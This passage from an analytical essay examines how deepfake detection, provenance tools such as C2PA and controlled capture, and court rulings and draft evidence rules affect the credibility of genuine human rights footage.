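Of the 140 clips the detector flags, 95 (about 68%) are real. The archive has so many more real clips than fakes that a small error rate on the real ones produces most of the flags. An official who wanted to discredit the archive could truthfully announce that a detector had flagged 140 of its videos.

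How often a flag is right depends heavily on how common fakes are. AI-made fakes accounted for 4.6% of the checks by the Brazilian fact-checking agency Lupa in 2024 and 25% in 2025, according to Agência Brasil's *A study shows growth in AI use for political content* (2026). Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026) puts the share of AI-generated false content in the British fact-checkers' own work at nearly a quarter. If 250 of the 1,000 clips were fake, the same detector would flag 225 fakes and 75 real clips, so three out of four flags would be right. But fact-checkers choose material that already looks suspicious. An archive of videos from witnesses it knows should contain far fewer fakes, and false alarms do the most damage there.

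Of the 860 clips that the detector passes, 855 are real. That is just over 99%, but 95% of the whole archive is real anyway, and the improvement assumes that the detector catches new kinds of fake as reliably as old ones.

### Recording proof at the moment of filming

Detection starts once a file is in doubt, often after it has lost much of its quality. Provenance technology instead records information about the file from the beginning. Vazquez Llorente and McDermott Rees's first recommendation is to invest in this technology. They write that it can establish where and when someone filmed while protecting that person's privacy.

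In controlled capture, the method eyeWitness uses, the process runs roughly as follows:

1. The witness films inside the app instead of using the phone's ordinary camera.
2. The app logs details such as the time and place, and calculates a cryptographic hash, a short code derived from the contents of the file. Any later change to those contents produces a different hash.
3. The organisation that receives the file keeps the original and records who handles it.
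4. An investigator calculates the hash again. If it matches, the contents have not changed since the app created the first one.

Vazquez Llorente and McDermott Rees describe eyeWitness as the first and only such tool proven in criminal trials, as of June 2024. Vazquez Llorente helped build it, so she isn't a neutral judge of its value, but the argument for it doesn't depend on her authority. A matching hash is evidence that nobody altered the file, and the experts in the Ghanaian case struggled to provide such evidence. Witnesses still have to install the app and learn to use it, but controlled capture moves much of the work of proving authenticity to a time before anyone has challenged the video.

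C2PA, the standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, applies a similar idea to ordinary cameras and editing software. A device or program attaches a "manifest", a set of statements about where the file came from, how someone edited it and whether AI was involved. This information is publicly called Content Credentials. The device or program ties the manifest to the file cryptographically and adds a digital signature, backed by a certificate that identifies the signer. Other software can check the signature and warn viewers if somebody has tampered with the manifest.

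The protection is narrower than some advertising for C2PA suggests. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that the designers did not intend the standard to determine authenticity. The standard also lets software exclude parts of a file from the check, so someone could alter those parts without detection. Viewers also cannot tell from a valid signature what happened in front of the lens. If Myanmar's army had filmed Phyo Min Thein's confession with a C2PA camera, the credentials could have been valid even if the confession was forced.

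### Low adoption, exposure and missing credentials

Few witnesses have these tools when they need them. The first consumer camera with C2PA built in was a Leica, released in October 2023, and more than two years later Wojciak and anlen still described provenance as far from widely adopted. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), screenshots, re-encoding and most ways of uploading a file also strip out the credentials. A witness could film with a C2PA camera and send the video through a messaging app, and the journalist who received it would have no credentials to check. Controlled capture avoids some of this by keeping an original, but it only helps people who installed the app before they needed to film.

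A more serious danger is that authenticity data can identify the person filming. In July 2026 WITNESS published *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk*, which describes seven scenarios of misuse. Techdirt's *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* quotes two of them at length. In one invented case, a documentary maker gives her name when she installs editing software, and the software attaches it by default to everything she exports. She later films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise, and submits the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, but her name is still attached to the file.

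In a second scenario, a human rights organisation removes its identity from footage of a war zone but leaves the signature of the software it used. The same signature appears on videos the organisation publishes openly. Because so few people in the region use that software, a government can match the footage to those videos and work out who was filming. Even checking a file can create a record, because the viewer's device may contact an outside server that logs what the person checked, when and from where.

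These cases are hypothetical, and the report doesn't argue for abandoning C2PA. WITNESS supports provenance and co-chairs the C2PA task force on threats and harms, which makes its criticism more credible. That criticism also complicates Vazquez Llorente's statement that provenance can protect privacy, which is true of a careful design but not of every product that meets the standard. A government could even require journalists to register with a national authority before their work carried credentials, without any change to the technical specification.

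Credentials could also make footage without them look suspicious. WITNESS warns in *Our Work on AI* that much online content will always lack traceable provenance. This will include old recordings, video from cheap phones and files whose provenance data a platform has stripped. Lin and colleagues worry about the opposite mistake, that when platforms label AI content, users will assume anything unlabelled is real. Both inferences are wrong because missing credentials are not evidence either way. But an official who now says "that's AI" could soon ask why the video has no credentials, which sounds more reasonable and takes as little effort. The witness may have removed them to stay alive, and explaining this publicly might require her to reveal that she was there.

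## Claims of fakery in court and the prosecutor's task

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide. In *Deepfakes in the Dock*, Vazquez Llorente predicts that if the court does nothing, deepfakes will overwhelm the staff who sift evidence, and doubt about authentic recordings will lead to the acquittal of guilty people. She accepts that somebody could also use a deepfake to frame an innocent person, but she thinks this is less likely.

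The job of separating real evidence from fake falls mainly on the prosecutor, who must investigate incriminating and exonerating circumstances equally. Defence lawyers can limit their search to what helps their client, but the prosecutor's staff can't stop once they have enough good videos to convict. If a clip seems to show the accused in another city on the day of a massacre, they have to find out whether it is real, and a supporter of the accused could send them fifty such clips with almost no effort.

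Prosecutors still have work to do after a reassuring forensic result. WITNESS consulted experts about two audio files and a video from the social media channels of Sudan's Rapid Support Forces or their leader, whose alleged crimes the ICC prosecutor is investigating. The experts found no sign of AI manipulation, but warned that their models were less accurate in languages other than English. Vazquez Llorente adds that someone could still have edited the files without AI.

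Quick reports in *Toward Cybersecurity Standards for Digital Evidence at the ICC* that the prosecutor's online portal received 74,803 submissions containing more than 400,000 files between its launch in May 2023 and October 2024. Nobody has published a count of the fakes among them, so the figures show a heavy workload but not that deepfakes caused it.

Genuine footage can also cause problems for the prosecutor. *New evidence, new challenges* (McDermott, Hausknecht and Liefgreen, 2026) quotes an ICC judge who imagined witnesses sending 15,000 videos to the International Bar Association, which passes 1,000 to the prosecutor. The defence would ask for the other 14,000, which the prosecutor wouldn't have.

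### The Tarasov photograph

The European Court of Human Rights dealt with a claim of fakery in *Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*. The evidence included a photograph that a Russian soldier, Stanislav Tarasov, had posted on the social network VK. It had helped to place him and his unit at Pavlovka, from which artillery had fired into Ukraine in 2014. There were two versions of the photograph, one showing the number 758 on a tank behind Tarasov and one without the number.

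Russia argued that the difference pointed to manipulation. It also said that a slight halo around Tarasov might indicate a montage, and that the whole column of tanks might be copies of one vehicle. The difference arose because Tarasov had replaced his profile picture with a version that lacked the number. In November 2022 the court's Grand Chamber noted this explanation. It found that Russia's remaining points only indicated "potential" fakery and fell "quite significantly short" of establishing that anyone had fabricated the photograph.

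Vazquez Llorente and McDermott Rees present this in their Just Security article as a rare case of a party implying that AI had made a piece of evidence. But montage and copied tanks are old tricks that don't require AI, so it is a loose example of a deepfake defence. As with the enhanced image in Minneapolis, Russia's claim had some basis in fact, because one version of the picture had been edited. The claim failed because somebody found a specific explanation for the discrepancy.

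The reasoning may not carry over to a criminal trial. The Grand Chamber faulted Russia for failing to establish fabrication, but a criminal defendant needs only a reasonable doubt.

### Reffitt and later criminal cases

At Guy Reffitt's trial over the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, his lawyer suggested that incriminating evidence might be a deepfake. The jury convicted him in March 2022. Jurors don't explain their verdicts, so it is unclear whether they thought the suggestion absurd or found enough other evidence to convict without deciding whether the disputed evidence was real.

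*Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) explains why the Iowa Supreme Court upheld the conviction in *State v. Amyda*. A woman had received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, her clothes and the tattoo on the defendant's hand. Police never found the device that made the recording and couldn't establish the file's history. The defence pointed to well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this video. The case is encouraging for people with genuine footage because the court upheld the conviction without the technical proof that provenance tools supply.

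The ICC took more steps to assess disputed videos in its 2024 judgment against Al Hassan, in a case from Mali. The prosecution had not formally authenticated the videos, and the defence challenged their authenticity. The judges found them reliable because a witness and a geolocation expert identified the same places, another expert examined the metadata, and authenticated videos showed similar scenes.

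A New York case shows why it matters who hears a claim of fakery. A defence lawyer told jurors, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured", and the defendant won. The jurors may have had other reasons for their verdict, and nothing suggests that the lawyer blamed AI. A federal court reversed the judgment in 2021. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which proposes changes to the rules of US federal courts, cites the case as proof that judges can already control such arguments. But judges can do so only if they notice the argument and step in.

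### What the TRUE project has found

McDermott Rees leads TRUE and Vazquez Llorente advises it, so the project is not fully independent of the argument it tests. Its results so far do little to support her prediction of acquittals.

By June 2024, the project had found that claims of AI fakery were rare in case law. Jenkins, Lamers James and Hausknecht later reported in *Assessing the Impact of Deepfakes on Trust in Evidence* that the project had not yet seen anyone use the liar's dividend in mass atrocity proceedings. According to McDermott and colleagues, the central questions in domestic trials for international crimes are more often whether a recording is relevant and what it can prove about the accused. For example, a commander's lawyer can accept that a video of a burning village is real but deny that it shows who gave the order.

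McDermott and colleagues also interviewed 12 ICC judges between October 2022 and March 2025, 11 of whom were then serving on the court, which normally has 18 judges. The judges did not expect deepfakes to make it easier for a party to get real evidence excluded. One said that the test is reasonable doubt and "not about all doubt", so a lawyer who merely called a video a deepfake would not succeed. Only one of the 12 wanted new rules on admissibility.

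One judge thought that the party relying on a recording must prove it is real, while another thought it wasteful to demand technical proof for videos that nobody disputes. If more judges took the stricter view, the burden of truth would become legal as well as practical.

These interviews are good evidence of what judges believe they would do, but weaker evidence of what they will do when faced with a convincing denial. Three of the 12 judges had not come across the word "deepfake" before the study, and two of those learned it from the project's consent paperwork. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier criticise American courts more broadly in a paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026). They argue that the rules of evidence rest on the unstated assumption that judges and jurors can tell genuine media from synthetic media, or at least know when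 they can't.

For its mock jury exercise in September 2023, TRUE recorded a fictional criminal trial that featured a real video of an airstrike in Yemen. Researchers transcribed and analysed the jurors' deliberations. Jenkins and colleagues report that jurors generally accepted the video as authentic because they trusted the expert witness, and that deepfakes were not central to their discussions. The jurors were more troubled that the person who filmed the video was unavailable to testify.

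That last finding may matter more to human rights groups than any finding about AI. A witness who stays anonymous for fear of being killed loses credibility with jurors even if no one mentions deepfakes. But the exercise doesn't show how jurors would react if the defence claimed that real evidence was fake. Jenkins and colleagues don't say how many jurors took part, and they don't describe comparing a trial in which the defence alleges a deepfake with one in which it doesn't. The jurors also had an expert to rely on, and many real cases won't have one.

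In one of the project's psychological experiments, researchers told participants how well they had spotted deepfakes, hoping to reduce overconfidence. The feedback didn't make them more accurate, and it lowered confidence slightly in only one version of the experiment. But, worryingly, it made participants more suspicious that later videos were deepfakes. Even a modest lesson about deepfakes may therefore make people warier of real footage.

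### Why the deepfake defence is rare

The Federal Judicial Center, the research arm of the US federal courts, surveyed federal trial judges in January 2026, and 931 (45%) replied. Only 15 had seen a party challenge a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake, and most of those judges had seen it only once. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published the survey in its agenda book for May 2026. The results don't separate false claims from correct ones, so false claims may be even rarer.

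Lawyers may avoid the claim because they expect judges to reject it. The Iowa ruling and the ICC interviews support this explanation, but the survey supports it less well. Eight judges had required the challenger to show something before they looked further, while nine had not. In those nine courtrooms, a bare allegation may have been enough to make the other side start proving its evidence was real.

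Timing may explain the low numbers. International trials take years, and much of the footage in recent ones is older than convincing AI video. One ICC judge told McDermott and colleagues that phone videos from Timbuktu "can't be deepfakes" and that judges would have to be more demanding with material from Ukraine. If so, the low numbers are weak evidence for or against Vazquez Llorente's prediction.

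The harm may also come before trial. A human rights group may decide not to submit a video it can't prove real, or an investigator may set it aside, and no court will ever rule on it. Rewald, Simon and colleagues, in *When Tech Disrupts Faster Than Rules Adapt*, warn that practitioners who distrust all digital media may demand so much corroboration that useful evidence goes unused, though they don't document a case. Doubts about a video could also go unstated at the ICC itself, which lets parties submit evidence freely and usually leaves questions of admissibility until the end of the trial. Judges might give the video little weight and never explain why.

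Researchers could tell these explanations apart. If timing is the reason, deepfake claims should become more common as trials reach footage filmed after 2022, which TRUE could check by sorting its database of cases by the date of filming. If judges are deterring the claim, it should stay rare in those newer cases, and defence lawyers should say in interviews that they considered it and dropped it. Evidence rejected before trial would not appear in case law. To find it, researchers would need the records of human rights groups and prosecutors, including the files they rejected and their reasons, and would have to ask forensic experts to re-examine a sample. Finding many authentic videos that had been rejected as suspected AI would strongly support Vazquez Llorente's argument, even if no defendant had ever called a video a deepfake.

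The survey also can't settle which danger is larger, because it can't count fakes that nobody questions. One judge mentioned an informant in Texas who gave the government false audiovisual evidence, which led to the indictment of an innocent person. Brinsa (2026) cautions in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* that nobody has established that AI produced the evidence. Still, the case is a reminder that prosecutors can be too trusting as well as too sceptical.

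### Remedies short of a higher bar

Vazquez Llorente wants the ICC to invest in provenance, detection and human expertise, and says none of them will be enough alone. For provenance, she favours controlled capture. She would use detection tools for the initial sorting of material, not for final verdicts on authenticity. She would also add specialists in synthetic media and forensics to the court's list of expert witnesses to explain these techniques to judges.

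The mock jurors trusted an expert witness, which gives some support to using such witnesses. But McDermott and colleagues point out that no formal qualification exists for experts on user-generated evidence, and defence teams often have less money to hire them.

Triage carries a risk that Vazquez Llorente doesn't discuss. In a mostly genuine collection, most of the files a detector flags may be real. If staff set flagged files aside, real evidence will be lost without any court knowing. Some of it might clear an accused person, and the prosecutor has a duty to consider the accused too. It would be safer to use the flags to decide which files a person examines first, and never to discard a file because of a flag alone.

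She and McDermott Rees propose "a helpful middle ground" for the law, in which judges would publish guidelines on the information that should accompany a recording, such as its metadata, where someone found it and who has handled it since. The two also helped write a guide for judges on evaluating online images. UKRI's *Can deepfakes undermine justice?* quotes a Ukrainian Supreme Court judge who says the research has given judges there a clear view of such evidence. However, UKRI funds TRUE, and the judge's praise doesn't show whether the guide improves decisions.

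The Canadian Judicial Council has taken a similar approach, issuing non-binding guidance that warns judges about the deepfake defence by name. According to Lee (2026) in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, judges should neither accept a claim of fakery just because the technology exists nor dismiss it without consideration. The guidance cites an Ontario case, *R. v. Medow*, in which the court rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage. Wilbur (2026) reports in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* that Ontario also wants binding rules for civil cases, and that a committee there has drafted some that cover deepfakes.

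Quick argues for stricter standards at the ICC, including a cryptographic hash of each file and a log of how investigators acquired it. Missing records would reduce a video's weight but would not keep it out of the trial. This is close to Vazquez Llorente's position. However, a video that judges admit but give little weight may not help the witness much more than one they exclude.

### The American draft rule

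Under the current US Rule 901, a party offering a recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable person to find it authentic. The advisory committee has drafted an addition, Rule 901(c), which would work in two steps:

1. A party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item must present enough evidence to support that finding. Merely calling it a deepfake would not be enough.
2. If the challenger succeeds, the party offering the item must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

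The first step would protect people with genuine footage from unsupported claims of fakery, and judges like the nine who required nothing from challengers would have to apply that protection. The next step could hurt people with genuine footage. According to the committee's draft note, testimony from a witness with knowledge of the item would not ordinarily meet the higher standard, because the witness might have been fooled.

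Much therefore depends on how easily a challenger can get past the opening step. Brinsa reports that the committee's reporter, Daniel Capra, has proposed a list of facts that could help a challenger do so, including missing metadata, gaps in the chain of custody and the absence of the original file. Real footage that has passed through messaging apps commonly has these features. A government's lawyer could truthfully point to them, and an activist who says "I filmed this" might then need an expert to be believed. The Iowa video, which had no device or digital history, might have been harder to admit under such a rule.

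In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules decided that an amendment on deepfakes was not yet warranted because courts had seen so few examples, but it kept the draft ready in case that changed. In October it heard from a panel of experts that included Shira Anderson, policy counsel at OpenAI. Brinsa reports that Anderson thinks no scientific method will exist to detect AI images. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project on AI evidence.

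If Anderson is right, both the case for a rule against fakes and Vazquez Llorente's worry are stronger, because experts couldn't show that a genuine file is real by examining it either. Both sides would have to rely on the file's history and on other evidence. The small number of disputes so far is a reason to wait, and the risk to poorly documented footage is a reason to prefer her guidelines to the draft's second step. A rule containing only the opening requirement would give witnesses most of the benefit with few drawbacks.

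### Who controls the standards

In July 2025 lawyers and technologists met in The Hague to draft guidance that investigators could use immediately. The organisers, the Fénix Foundation and the Starling Lab, identified eight principles, or "pillars". Four adapt existing ideas about evidence, namely a record of how investigators handled it, corroboration, provenance and the avoidance of prejudice. The others are explainability, literacy, collaboration and independence. Rewald and colleagues suggest, for instance, that experts might check a file's provenance before anyone watches it, because a vivid fake can influence people even after they learn it is fake.

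Hamilton and Okeowo (2025), in *Digital Evidence*, welcome work on new standards but warn about who controls them. People in Syria and elsewhere began filming atrocities on their phones because outsiders couldn't get in. As professionals developed protocols to satisfy international courts, expertise moved from those communities towards institutions in the Global North. Okeowo works at WITNESS, Vazquez Llorente's former organisation.

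Hamilton and Okeowo's Nigerian example is closer to Vazquez Llorente's central fear than the recordings from Gabon, Myanmar and India. In October 2020, security forces fired on unarmed protesters at the Lekki Toll Gate in Lagos, and a musician known as DJ Switch broadcast it live. The army denied having been there, then later admitted it. The information minister called DJ Switch a purveyor of fake news, and a year later he was still describing a "phantom massacre". Many activists felt vindicated only when CNN published an investigation that corroborated their videos. As far as Hamilton and Okeowo report, the government did not blame AI, which suggests that deepfakes add to an existing imbalance.

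Local people can also know things that distant experts miss. The Rohingya archivists whom WITNESS trained to catalogue videos of atrocities in Myanmar knew that Alel Chaung and Aley Chaung were different places. An outsider might have thought they were two spellings of the same name. To locate villages that the army had razed, the archive relied on people who remembered where the villages had stood and could go there to record the coordinates.

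Hamilton and Okeowo would start by asking communities what they need, which is more often training in basic skills such as reverse image searching than advanced software. Such training would help activists answer a minister on the news, but it wouldn't always satisfy a judge in The Hague, so Vazquez Llorente is right that courts need specialists too. The two approaches work best together if judges treat local knowledge as evidence of authenticity in its own right, as the Iowa court did when it relied on a woman who recognised her own bedroom.
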